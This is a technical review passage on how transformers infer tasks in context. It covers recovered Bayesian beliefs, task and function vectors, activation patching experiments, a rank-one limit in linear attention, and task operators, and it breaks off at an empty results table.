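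Another experiment used hidden Markov models. Each sequence started with a description of the model's probabilities, so the transformer had to track the unobserved state, not the task. At the training length of 20 symbols, its uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.000075 bits on average. At 50 symbols the error was 0.029 bits. Precision depends on the set-up, as another transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits in a comparison of architectures. On linear regression the match was less close, with a divergence of 0.034 from the correct prediction, compared with 0.22 for a feedforward network.

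Two distributions can have the same uncertainty and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full predictions in the matching and hidden-Markov experiments and found them very close. But identical predictions for the next item can come from different beliefs about the task. Suppose one predictor assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair, and another assigns equal probability to the coin landing heads 40% of the time and 60% of the time. Both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads.

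The two beliefs differ in their longer predictions, and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this to recover a network's beliefs from its output alone. The network continues a sequence by repeatedly sampling an item from its own predictions and adding it to the context. Under the first belief, a long continuation settles near 50% heads. Under the second, early heads make later heads more likely, so it settles near 40% or 60%. Each continuation thus gives one sample from the network's posterior over tasks, and continuations of an empty sequence give samples from its prior.

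Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on draws from urns, linear regression and Markov chains. With four to eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched the list of training tasks, and the recovered posteriors on sequences from those tasks matched the memorising predictor's, though less clearly for Markov chains. With more tasks, the posterior moved towards the generalising predictor's. At intermediate numbers of tasks, it first approached the generalising posterior during training, then returned to the memorising one. So the changes that earlier studies had seen in predictions also occur in the implied beliefs. For urns, the recovered posterior showed the switch to generalising at a sequence length where comparing predictions did not.

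One regression result remains unexplained. When a network trained on eight tasks was given a sequence from an unseen task, its recovered posterior matched neither reference. The network's belief may differ from both references, or the method may not apply. The method assumes that the network's continuations behave, in the long run, like data from one fixed task, and Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for trained transformers. They also have not compared the recovered posteriors with activations. Applying their method to the networks of Yan and colleagues would show whether the position in the triangle matches the belief implied by the networks' continuations.

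## Task vectors from input-output examples in small transformers

Many experiments on in-context learning use prompts made of separate examples instead of one continuous sequence. Such a prompt lists inputs with their outputs and ends with a new input, the query:

$$x_1,\; y_1,\; x_2,\; y_2,\; \dots,\; x_k,\; y_k,\; x_{k+1}$$

Here the task is the function $f$ that produces every output, $y_i = f(x_i)$. It could be a linear function with particular weights, or a rule such as translating an English word into Spanish. The query has the same role as the current state in a Markov chain.

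Input-output examples allow a stricter test than swapping vectors between two sequences. Researchers can record a vector from a prompt with examples and insert it into a prompt that contains only a query. The query alone doesn't identify the task, so any improvement over guessing must come from the vector. Hendel and colleagues introduced this test for pretrained language models.

### Regression without the examples

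Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran the test on small transformers trained from scratch. In their main experiment, the task was a list of six weights $w$, and the output was $y = w^\top x$ without noise. They drew new weights for every prompt from a mixture of six Gaussians, each centred on a vector with a single 1 and five zeros. The network could therefore learn the six centres, but it had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. It had three layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no positional encoding, and they trained it on 76.8 million prompts with up to 63 examples each.

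Every prompt starts with a placeholder token $z$, which gives the vector a place to go when there are no examples. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on $z, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k$ and record the residual stream at $y_k$ after layer $l$.
2. Run it on $z, x_{\text{test}}$ and overwrite the residual stream at $z$ after the same layer with the recorded vector.
3. Compare the output with $f(x_{\text{test}})$.

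Yang and colleagues try every layer and keep the one with the lowest average error over 50 prompts that share the same function.

With the inserted vector, the squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a predictor without information about the task. The weights are drawn from one of six Gaussians. If each weight varies around its centre with standard deviation 1/4, the best guess without examples has an error of $1 + 6/16 - 1/6 \approx 1.21$, which matches the baseline. (The paper gives 1/4 as the variance, which would make the error 2.33.) A predictor given only the Gaussian that the weights came from would have an error of $6/16 \approx 0.38$. The error with the inserted vector is lower, so the vector seems to contain some information about the weights themselves.

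The result depends on using many prompts. With a single prompt, the inserted vector did no better than guessing, and with 50 it still did slightly worse than the network does when given the examples. Yang and colleagues write that more prompts make the vector more concentrated, which suggests that they average the vectors. However, their formula uses the extra prompts only to choose the layer. A single prompt contains enough evidence to identify the task, because six noise-free examples determine the six weights. The single-prompt vector therefore probably fails because the activation at $y_k$ also contains a lot of information about the particular examples, which averaging over prompts removes. If so, the successful vector contains less of this extra information than anything the network uses while it reads a single prompt.

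The attention pattern fits a running estimate. In one head of the second layer, each input position attends mainly to the output just before it, and each output position attends to itself and to the previous output. At the end of this layer, the activations for three test functions form clusters that overlap considerably.

### Where a vector forms and where it does not

Yang and colleagues varied the number of weights from four to nine and the number of layers from three to eight. The inserted vector worked best with at most seven weights and three to five layers. In an ordinary eight-layer network, it gave nearly random predictions. They suggest that a deeper network can compute the least-squares solution directly while it processes the query, so it doesn't need to store an estimate of the weights. They also suggest that deeper networks spread task information over several layers. A test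 that inserts one vector after one layer can't distinguish these explanations.

Increasing the width from 64 to 256 dimensions weakened the task vector in linear regression and in a variant with outputs $\sin(w^\top x)$. But it strengthened the vector in a whole-number task with outputs $(ax+b) \bmod 1000$ and only nine combinations of $a$ and $b$. The best layer was the second of three for linear regression, the third of six for the sine task, and one of the last for the whole-number task.

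Longer prompts do not always help either. In several networks with five or seven weights, the vector was most useful after about four examples, just before the network's ordinary error levelled off, and then became less useful. Four examples are too few to determine five weights, so the vector in these networks was most useful before the prompt fully specified the task.

Restricting attention to the last few positions kept the vector stable over longer prompts but made ordinary predictions slightly worse. The worse predictions are easy to explain for the narrowest window, which covers the current position and the two before it. With this window, five layers can use information from at most ten positions back, or five examples, but determining six weights takes six examples.

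The prompt format made the largest difference. When Yang and colleagues put an arrow token between each input and its output, as Hendel and colleagues had done with language models, none of four extraction methods found a usable vector. The methods included adding the vector to the activation instead of overwriting it, and learning how to combine the two. They probably failed because a language model has learned from text what an arrow means, whereas in these networks an arrow is only an extra position for computation.

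### Training a network to form a vector

Since ordinary training produces a weak vector or none, Yang and colleagues added the insertion test to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(z, x_{\text{test}};\, h_i^{(l)}),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

$M$ is the network, $P_i$ is the prompt with $i$ examples and the next query, and $\ell$ measures the error. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the error on a separate query when the network receives only $h_i^{(l)}$, the activation at the $i$-th output after a chosen layer $l$. Gradients also flow back through $h_i^{(l)}$, so the early layers learn to encode the task in it and the later layers learn to use it.

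In eight-layer networks, the added loss brought the error with an inserted vector close to the error with the examples if the chosen layer was in the middle of the network or later. Ordinary predictions stayed about as good as before. In the three-layer network, the vector also needed fewer prompts: it matched the accuracy of ordinary predictions with five.

The added loss, which forces the network to encode the task in a vector at one place, also improved performance on some new kinds of prompt but reduced it on others. In the whole-number task, networks trained with the loss did much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt, and those trained on the sine task did better when a square root replaced the sine. For linear regression, the gains were small, and the networks did worse than ordinary ones when Yang and colleagues scaled up the weights and inputs.

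They also tested the method on sequences from hidden Markov models and from finite automata (machines that move between states as they read symbols). Networks trained with the added loss predicted better in both settings, including when some of the examples were wrong. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because the added loss uses short sequences in much the same format as the test.

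### Encoding and decoding emerge together

Examining a finished network can't show whether its vectors became separable before later layers learned to use them or at the same time. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tracked both changes during training. They used regression with 16 inputs divided into four groups of four. In each prompt, only one group has nonzero weights, and this group counts as the task. The weights within the group are new in every prompt, so the network still has to estimate them. Knowing the group reduces the number of unknown weights from 16 to four, so about four examples are enough when there is little noise.

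The network has 12 layers. In the main run, it went through three stages:

- At first, the activations for the four groups overlapped, and the network's errors resembled those of a general method for 16 inputs.
- Then one group separated from the other three, and for this group the errors dropped to the level of a four-input regression.
- Finally, all four groups separated, and the network used a four-input regression for each.

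Patching confirmed that later layers used the clusters. Han and colleagues replaced the activation after layer 5 with the average activation for a chosen group. During the second stage, swapping averages among the three overlapping groups did little harm, but swapping them between the two clusters sharply increased the error. At the end of training, inserting any wrong group's average increased the error, while inserting the correct group's average reduced it.

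Han and colleagues conclude that encoding and decoding depend on each other. This is plausible for the same reason that the two layers of an induction head form together. Separating the groups doesn't reduce the loss until later layers treat them differently, and later layers can't do that until the groups are separate. But patching at only two points in training cannot show whether encoding or decoding begins to change first. The stages also vary between runs. In two of three repeats, the loss for one group again changed separately from the other three, while in the third repeat all four fell together.

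Networks do not separate every task an experimenter defines. Han and colleagues trained a network on eight groups in two sets of four. Inputs overlapped within each set but not between sets, and the network separated the two sets but not the groups within them. The paper gives conflicting accounts of another experiment, which mixed different kinds of regression. According to the main text, the kinds overlapped even though the network predicted most of them well, perhaps because one method solves them all. The appendix lists a different mixture and reports clear clusters.

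### A nearest-neighbour score

To measure separation in the original space, Han and colleagues define a score called task decodability. They collect 100 activations for each task at one layer, from the position just before the answer. For each activation, they find the ten nearest others and let them vote on the task. The score is the fraction of correct votes:

$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1[\hat z_i = z_i],$$

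where $S$ is the whole collection, $z_i$ is the true task and $\hat z_i$ is the winner of the vote. The score does not assume that the clusters are Gaussian, and enlarging all the activations leaves it unchanged. It depends heavily on which tasks are in the collection, because very different tasks are easy to tell apart.

Han and colleagues tested pretrained language models on two families of similar tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence and returns the first word of a given part of speech, such as a noun or verb. In the other, it applies an operation such as AND or XOR to two binary numbers. Inputs within a family look alike, so the tasks cannot be told apart by their inputs alone. Each family also includes a control with random answers.

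In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher scores generally had higher accuracy. AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed distinct clusters, while XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with the random control. Inserting the average activation of the correct task raised accuracy by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks and only about 2% for overlapping ones. The link between score and accuracy also appeared in a larger Llama model, three Gemma models and Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Score and accuracy also rose together across training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, though more gradually than in the small network.

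A correlation between tasks could arise because some tasks are simply easier in every respect. Han and colleagues therefore also changed the model or the prompt and measured both quantities again:

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Parts of speech: score | Parts of speech: accuracy | Binary operations: score | Binary operations: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 26% | 0.43 | 26% |
| Further training of the first ten layers | 0.95 | 69% | 0.85 | 90% |
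| Further training of the last ten layers | 0.68 | 34% | 0.43 | 66% |
| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34% | 0.90 | 57% |

Training the early layers improved accuracy much more than training the late ones, as one would expect if poor encoding were the main problem. But the more informative prompt gave the highest separation scores, and its accuracy was still far below that of the model with retrained early layers, so good separation does not guarantee high accuracy. Accuracy can also rise without better separation. Training the last ten layers raised it by 40 percentage points on binary operations, and this could not have affected the score, which Han and colleagues measured at an earlier layer. The score therefore indicates how well the model distinguishes the tasks, while accuracy also depends on how well later layers carry them out.

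### A vector that acts like one example

These experiments show when a usable vector appears but not what it consists of. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for it in linear transformers, which have no softmax and no feedforward blocks. Each example in their prompts is an input, an arrow and an output. One half of the residual stream is for inputs and the other is for outputs, and the arrow starts as zero in both.

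Their analysis of the training loss finds solutions in which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples into the last arrow position:

$$\varphi = \begin{pmatrix} X\beta\\ Y\beta\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum_i \beta_i x_i\\ \sum_i \beta_i y_i\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs, the columns of $Y$ are the outputs, and $\beta$ contains the weights. If the task is linear, so that $y_i = Wx_i$ for some matrix $W$, then $Y\beta = WX\beta$. The vector then has the form of an example from the same task, with input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$, although the prompt contained no such example.

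The analysis proves that training has stationary points of this kind, but it doesn't prove that training always reaches them. Dong and colleagues also trained linear transformers with up to three layers, and the best of 40 runs in each setting behaved as the analysis predicts. However, prompts with arrows gave no lower error than prompts without them, so forming the vector brings no direct benefit. A further calculation suggests that the vector might form anyway because it is a useful backup copy of the examples when training randomly removes some positions. Removing positions also favors spreading the weight over many examples, and when each position can read only earlier positions, the later examples get more weight. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models.

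### The rank-one limit

Given $n$ separate examples, a layer of linear attention can estimate the matrix, up to a scale factor, as

$$\hat W = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i^\top .$$

Each term has rank one, which means that it turns every input into a multiple of a single vector, $y_i$. The sum can have a higher rank because the terms can point in different directions. With the examples gone, the inserted vector is the only example left, and the estimate becomes

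$$\hat W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top, \qquad \hat W x = \big((X\beta)^\top x\big)\,Y\beta .$$

The bracket is a single number, so the network can only make its answer a longer or shorter version of $Y\beta$, whatever the query.

The simplest mapping that this rules out exchanges two coordinates:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Take the examples $(1,0)\to(0,1)$ and $(0,1)\to(1,0)$, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The combined input is $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ and the combined output is $(\beta_2,\beta_1)$.

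| Query | Correct answer | One vector, weights (1, 0) | One vector, weights (0.71, 0.71) | Two separate examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

If all the weight is on the first example, the second query gets no answer. Equal weights give both queries the same answer, halfway between the two correct ones. No other choice of weights works, because the correct answers point in different directions and all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie along a single direction.

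The same argument applies to any task that turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. Under a rank-one matrix, both $x$ and $y$ must be multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore express only two such tasks, copying ($y=x$) and negation ($y=-x$).

### A combination of examples compared with an even average

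The pooling circuit that Gibson and colleagues found also compresses a sequence into one vector, but it computes a nonlinear embedding of each pair before it averages. The order of these steps matters more than whether the weights are even. Suppose that a network computed all the products $y_i x_i^\top$ first and then averaged them evenly:

$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i^\top = W\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)$$

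Like the average of $y_i x_i$ in regression with a single output, this average approaches all of $W$ in a long prompt if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The weighted combination averages inputs and outputs separately before multiplying them, so it loses the information about which output belonged to which input. A linear embedding of the sticky and alternating chains loses pair information for the same reason.

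The combination has two advantages over the average of the products. It needs only $2d$ numbers instead of $d^2$, which is 2,000 instead of a million for vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Without noise, it is also an exact example of a linear task even in a short prompt, while the average of the products still only approximates $W$.

Noisy outputs change the comparison. Suppose the inputs are independent zero-mean Gaussians and the weights $\beta_i$ do not depend on them. The combined input and the combined noise then both have variance proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$, so combining any number of examples gives the same signal-to-noise ratio as a single example. The error in the average of the products, however, falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

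Combining examples can still accumulate evidence about the task if the examples share a feature. When every input is an English word and every output is a Spanish one, the differences between individual words average out, leaving one half of the vector to represent English and the other Spanish. Uneven weights make this averaging less reliable because fewer examples contribute much, but they help when the task changes partway through the prompt and only the recent examples are relevant.

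### Two-way tasks in language models

Dong and colleagues tested the limit in Llama-7B with tasks that run in both directions, such as turning lowercase letters into uppercase ones and uppercase letters into lowercase ones within the same prompt. They recorded the vector at the last arrow of a prompt with ten examples and inserted it into a prompt with none. The table compares the model's accuracy with the inserted vector to its accuracy when it sees the examples.

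| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions | Examples, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

The task vector works when all the examples in the prompt go in one direction, but fails when the prompt mixes both directions. The failure is clearest with letters. The model makes no mistakes when given the examples, but when given only the vector, it outputs the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. Copying (98%) and antonyms (73%) are exceptions, as the theory predicts if antonyms resemble opposite vectors.

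The failures match the prediction, but the rank-one limit can't be the whole explanation. Taken literally, it would also rule out translation in one direction, since a rank-one matrix would give every English word the same Spanish answer up to scale. A language model also has stored knowledge of the words, and the query's own vector stays in the residual stream. Adding the query back makes even the exchange of two coordinates possible with a rank-one matrix:

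$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging inputs and outputs separately explains the successes and failures more directly. In a one-way task, the outputs share a feature, such as being uppercase, and the average preserves it. In the two-way version, half the outputs are uppercase and half are lowercase, so the feature mostly cancels in both halves of the vector. The vector then encodes that the task involves letters, but not which case to produce. Antonyms may be an exception because "give the opposite" is a familiar rule that doesn't depend on direction.

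The theory of linear transformers may still describe part of what happens after a task vector is inserted. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) finds that a language model's later layers act on the vector in a largely linear way. These layers rotate vectors inserted early towards directions that favor the right answers, and mostly rescale vectors inserted late.

### Inserting several vectors

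If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should act like several examples and allow a higher rank. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B by giving the model a few real examples and replacing the activation at every arrow, each with a vector from a different ten-example prompt. The accuracies on two-way tasks were as follows:

| Real examples in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
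|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add one or two percentage points. Some of that gain could come from the additional data they bring in, since with four real examples the five vectors summarise 50 further examples, while a single vector summarises ten. Across all kinds of task, the average with four examples rose from 84.7% to 85.6%. Dong and colleagues attribute the small effect to the model's reliance on the last arrow, the only one that can collect information from the whole prompt.

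Cancellation could be another reason. In the two-coordinate example, vectors with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) together recover the exchange, while two vectors with equal weights only reproduce the same error. Several vectors therefore help only to the extent that they emphasise different examples, and vectors from random prompts of the same mixed task may all be similar.

Other experiments on language models found that one position may not hold enough of the task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), inserted activations almost never transferred a task until they replaced those at nearly all the output positions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) studied prompts that require several answers in a row, each from a different subtask. A vector from the colon before the first answer did not transfer the later subtasks. Inserting more vectors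 at the commas between answers partly restored them, though accuracy stayed below that for single tasks.

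## Averaged task representations in pretrained language models

Researchers have no exact posterior over tasks to compare with a pretrained language model's activations. They can still test whether the model combines the examples in a prompt into a vector that identifies the task, and whether later layers use that vector. Experiments support both ideas, but the vector works only at certain positions, and adding it to the residual stream reproduces only part of the examples' effect.

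### Extraction methods from 2023

The first experiments used older models, such as LLaMA and GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues tested insertion using prompts with examples such as "France → Paris", followed by a query and an arrow. They took the task vector from the residual stream at the last arrow. Information about the query can already reach that position in the early layers, so the vector might contain part of the answer. To avoid this, they recorded the vector with a dummy query and inserted it at the arrow after the real query.

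Inserting the vector at an intermediate layer worked best. On 18 tasks with single-token answers, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place and inserted the vector of a different task. When the examples were for giving the last item of a list and the vector was for giving the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Later layers could still attend to the examples, so this is good evidence that they rely mainly on the vector.

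Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry the task. Each attention layer of a language model contains several heads, which compute their own attention weights and add their own outputs to the residual stream. The method has three steps:

1. Run many prompts for one task, record each head's output at the last token, and average it over the prompts.
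2. Run prompts that pair the inputs with random outputs. Replace one head's output at a time with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Select the heads with the largest effect across tasks and add up their averages. The sum is the function vector.

Todd and colleagues built the function vector from 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. They added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, and compared this vector with the average of the whole residual stream. The table gives accuracy over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

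| Vector added to GPT-J | Query only | Prompt with mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| Average residual stream | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |

Hendel and colleagues overwrote the residual stream instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer, so the 9.5% is not evidence against their vectors.

The function vector also works outside the prompt format it was extracted from. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. Adding a vector in late layers had much less effect, so Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further nonlinear computation rather than simply favoring certain output words.

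### Averages over positions and averages over prompts

A function vector involves two averages that are easy to confuse:

$$a(p) = \sum_i \alpha_i(p)\,v_i(p), \qquad \bar a = \frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P} a(p)$$

On the left, a head averages the vectors $v_i$ over the positions $i$ of one prompt $p$, with attention weights $\alpha_i$. The model computes this average and can use it for its prediction. On the right, the researcher averages the head's output over $P$ prompts that the model processes separately. The task vector in Gibson and colleagues' pooling circuit is an average over positions.

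As with the regression vectors of Yang and colleagues, averaging over prompts can give a cleaner vector than the model has when it answers a single prompt. If each example contributes the same task direction plus independent noise with standard deviation 1, averaging ten examples within a prompt reduces the noise to 0.32, and averaging over 100 such prompts reduces it to 0.03. Averaging over prompts also averages out information about individual queries, which pooling within a prompt cannot do because each prompt has only one query. A successful function vector therefore shows that later layers respond to the task direction, but not that the model forms an equally clean vector from one prompt. Hendel and colleagues avoid this problem by taking each vector from a single prompt.

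Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined the average over positions directly, mainly in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They summed the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt, without averaging over prompts. To isolate the contribution of example $i$, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, which gave a vector $v_i$. They then fitted

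$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

with one weight per example position, shared across a batch of prompts. The mean cosine similarity between the fit and the true vector was at least 0.925, and inserting the fitted vector recovered most of the true vector's effect on accuracy. Some of this additivity comes with the architecture, since a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. But the architecture does not guarantee that the same weights will fit many prompts and several heads at once.

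On ordinary prompts, the heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the examples. Wang and colleagues measure evenness by the entropy of the attention weights divided by its maximum, and find it is above 0.95. A score that high still allows some imbalance, since weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 over three examples would score 0.95.

The weights become selective when some examples are ambiguous. In a task that capitalizes letters, "b → B" identifies the rule, while "B → B" also fits copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one. Equal weighting would give the clear examples a third of the weight, but the heads gave them more. The extra weight disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones. It shrank when they blocked attention between examples, so part of it depends on information that each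 example's representation takes in from earlier ones. The pooling circuit in the Markov-chain network, by contrast, weights all pairs equally.

### Decodable throughout the prompt, usable at a few tokens

A vector that identifies the task does not necessarily make the model perform it. Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these properties in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts mark each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". Once the model had read a full example, a linear decoder could identify almost perfectly, from any of these markers, which of 14 tasks the model was reading. Accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, though differences in vocabulary might explain some of the decoder's success on the 14 tasks.

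Li and colleagues then inserted the activation from each marker into the same marker of a prompt without examples. The activation from the colon just before the answer restored the task. For most tasks, activations from the other markers had almost no effect, even though the decoder could identify the task from them.

Decoding requires only a consistent difference between tasks, while transfer also requires later layers to use that difference. The training data may explain why later layers use it only before the answer. After "Q", the next token is always a colon, so predicting it doesn't require task information. In a Markov chain, the network has to predict a new state at every position, so it needs the task vector throughout the sequence.

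The separation is only partial. When Li and colleagues moved activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, the activations partly restored the task, so some of the earlier failures were due to where the vector was inserted and not only to what it contained. A decoder trained on the other markers also identified most tasks perfectly at the answer colon, and list tasks 75–81% of the time, so the positions share much of their information about task identity. All these tests changed one position and one layer at a time, and could miss a representation spread over several.

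The vector at the answer colon does accumulate evidence. For 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3, vectors from prompts with more examples transferred better, roughly in line with the model's accuracy when it could read those examples. The two exceptions were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at counting as they read more examples, but with 32 examples the vector still recovered less than half of their accuracy. So either this vector lacks some of what a model learns from a prompt, or later layers cannot use that information from a single position.

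### Twelve models and three personas

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan and colleagues tested whether 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters share the geometry of their small networks, where hidden states are mixtures of task vectors with posterior weights. For each of 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues, they averaged the hidden state at the colon after the query over 100 prompts. They then measured how much of the variation in hidden states from new prompts lies in the space spanned by these averages.

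This share peaked in the middle of every network, at 51–70%. For unnatural variants of the tasks, such as returning the first letter of a word or spelling the answer backwards, it was at most 12% in 11 of the models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, at 41%, where even ordinary prose scored 38% because its hidden states share a large common direction. A low share alone doesn't show that a task is unfamiliar, since a familiar task left out of the 12 could also lie mostly outside their space.

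The mixing weights also identified the task. With five candidate tasks, the largest weight belonged to the correct one about as often as chance after one example, at least 97% of the time after four, and always after 20. This was true even of Meta-Llama-3-8B, whose median accuracy on the 12 tasks was only 8%.

Yan and colleagues also studied a slower accumulation of evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one persona, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". The three personas were psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. They fitted the hidden state at the cue as a mixture of three persona vectors, with weights that sum to one. For psychopathy, the results were as follows:

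| Statements read | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the correct persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Variation explained by the persona vectors | 0% | 2% | 5% | 16% | 33% | 72% |

The ends of the upper row are less informative than the middle. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the weight must be 1/3. The persona vectors come from separate lists of 128 statements, so a weight near 1 at 128 statements mainly shows that different lists for the same persona give similar vectors. In between, the weight rises gradually, as one would expect if confidence were growing, but the persona vectors explain little of the hidden state until the list is long.

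Another result fits an average better than a posterior. When Yan and colleagues mixed statements from two personas in a list of 32, each persona's weight changed almost linearly with its share of the statements. A posterior should change much more sharply. If each statement favored its own persona by 2 to 1, 24 statements from one and 8 from the other would give odds of $2^{16}$, about 65,000 to 1. The linear response is closer to what averaging the statements would produce, unless the model also considers the possibility of a person with mixed traits. Yan and colleagues point out that the order of the statements doesn't matter, so a single attention layer could compute a sufficient summary. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the persona weights show the same pattern after the first layer.

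All this evidence is observational. In a version with yes-or-no questions, the weight on the correct persona correlated at 0.92 with how strongly Llama favored that persona's answers. But both quantities grow with the number of examples, so the correlation doesn't show that the weight causes the answers. Yan and colleagues leave steering along the persona vectors to future work.

### Subtracting a head's usual output

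A head writes something at every colon, whatever the task. A function vector made from raw averages includes this routine output, and adding the vector to a prompt that already ends in a colon partly duplicates it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, subtract the routine part:

$$r = \bar a - \hat a, \qquad \hat a = \sum_t \bar A_t\,\bar v_t$$

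$\hat a$ is estimated from ordinary text. $\bar A_t$ is the head's average attention from a colon to word type $t$, and $\bar v_t$ is the average vector it reads from that type. The difference $r$ is the head's deviation for the task. The length of $r$ can also be used to select heads, which requires only one forward pass per prompt and no mismatched examples.

Adler and colleagues tested every combination of the two selection methods and the two kinds of vector on Gemma-2-2B, using ten heads each time. The table shows accuracy on prompts without examples.

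| Task | Heads selected by replacement: raw average | Heads selected by replacement: deviation | Heads selected by deviation: raw average | Heads selected by deviation: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
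| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Subtracting the routine output helped, or did no harm, when the heads came from the replacement test of Todd and colleagues, but it did not help with the other selection. Neither way of choosing heads was better on every task. The two sets shared only two or three of their ten heads and came from different depths, yet on past tense both gave a vector that worked well. This model therefore has no single function vector for a task, because the vector depends on which heads the researcher includes and what baseline they subtract.

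When Adler and colleagues added the deviation vector for capitals to GPT-2 small, the smallest model they tested, the model output a capital city for all 120 test queries but almost never the right one. The vector specified the kind of answer, but the later layers did not compute which answer fitted the query. In larger models they often do, so the success of a function vector depends partly on what the model's later layers can compute.

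### Scaling as well as adding

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give a more basic reason why adding a fixed vector is not enough. Attention weights sum to one, so attention to the examples leaves less for the query. Let $C$ be the set of example positions, and let $u'$ be the output that a head would have if it could not attend to them. The head's actual output is

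$$u = \sum_{i\notin C}\alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i\in C}\alpha_i v_i = w\,u' + b,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that remains outside the examples and $b$ is the examples' contribution. This equation is exact for every prompt. The examples change the output by $b-(1-w)u'$, which depends on the query through $u'$, so no fixed vector can reproduce the change for every query.

For a single coordinate with $w=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, and two queries with $u'$ equal to 1 and −1, the best fixed addition is the average change, 0.5.

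| Output without examples | With examples | With the best fixed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The examples bring the two outputs closer together, but the fixed vector does not change the distance between them. This limit comes from the normalisation of softmax attention, so it is separate from the rank-one limit in linear transformers.

A task operator applies both the scaling and the addition. Xiong and colleagues record $w$ and $b$ for every head, at the fixed words of the prompt, the words of the query and the words of the answer. They average the values over 32 queries and apply them to prompts without examples. The averaging makes the operator approximate, because $w$ and $b$ also vary between queries. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was as follows:

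| Method | Translation | Reversing a sequence | Removing duplicates | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
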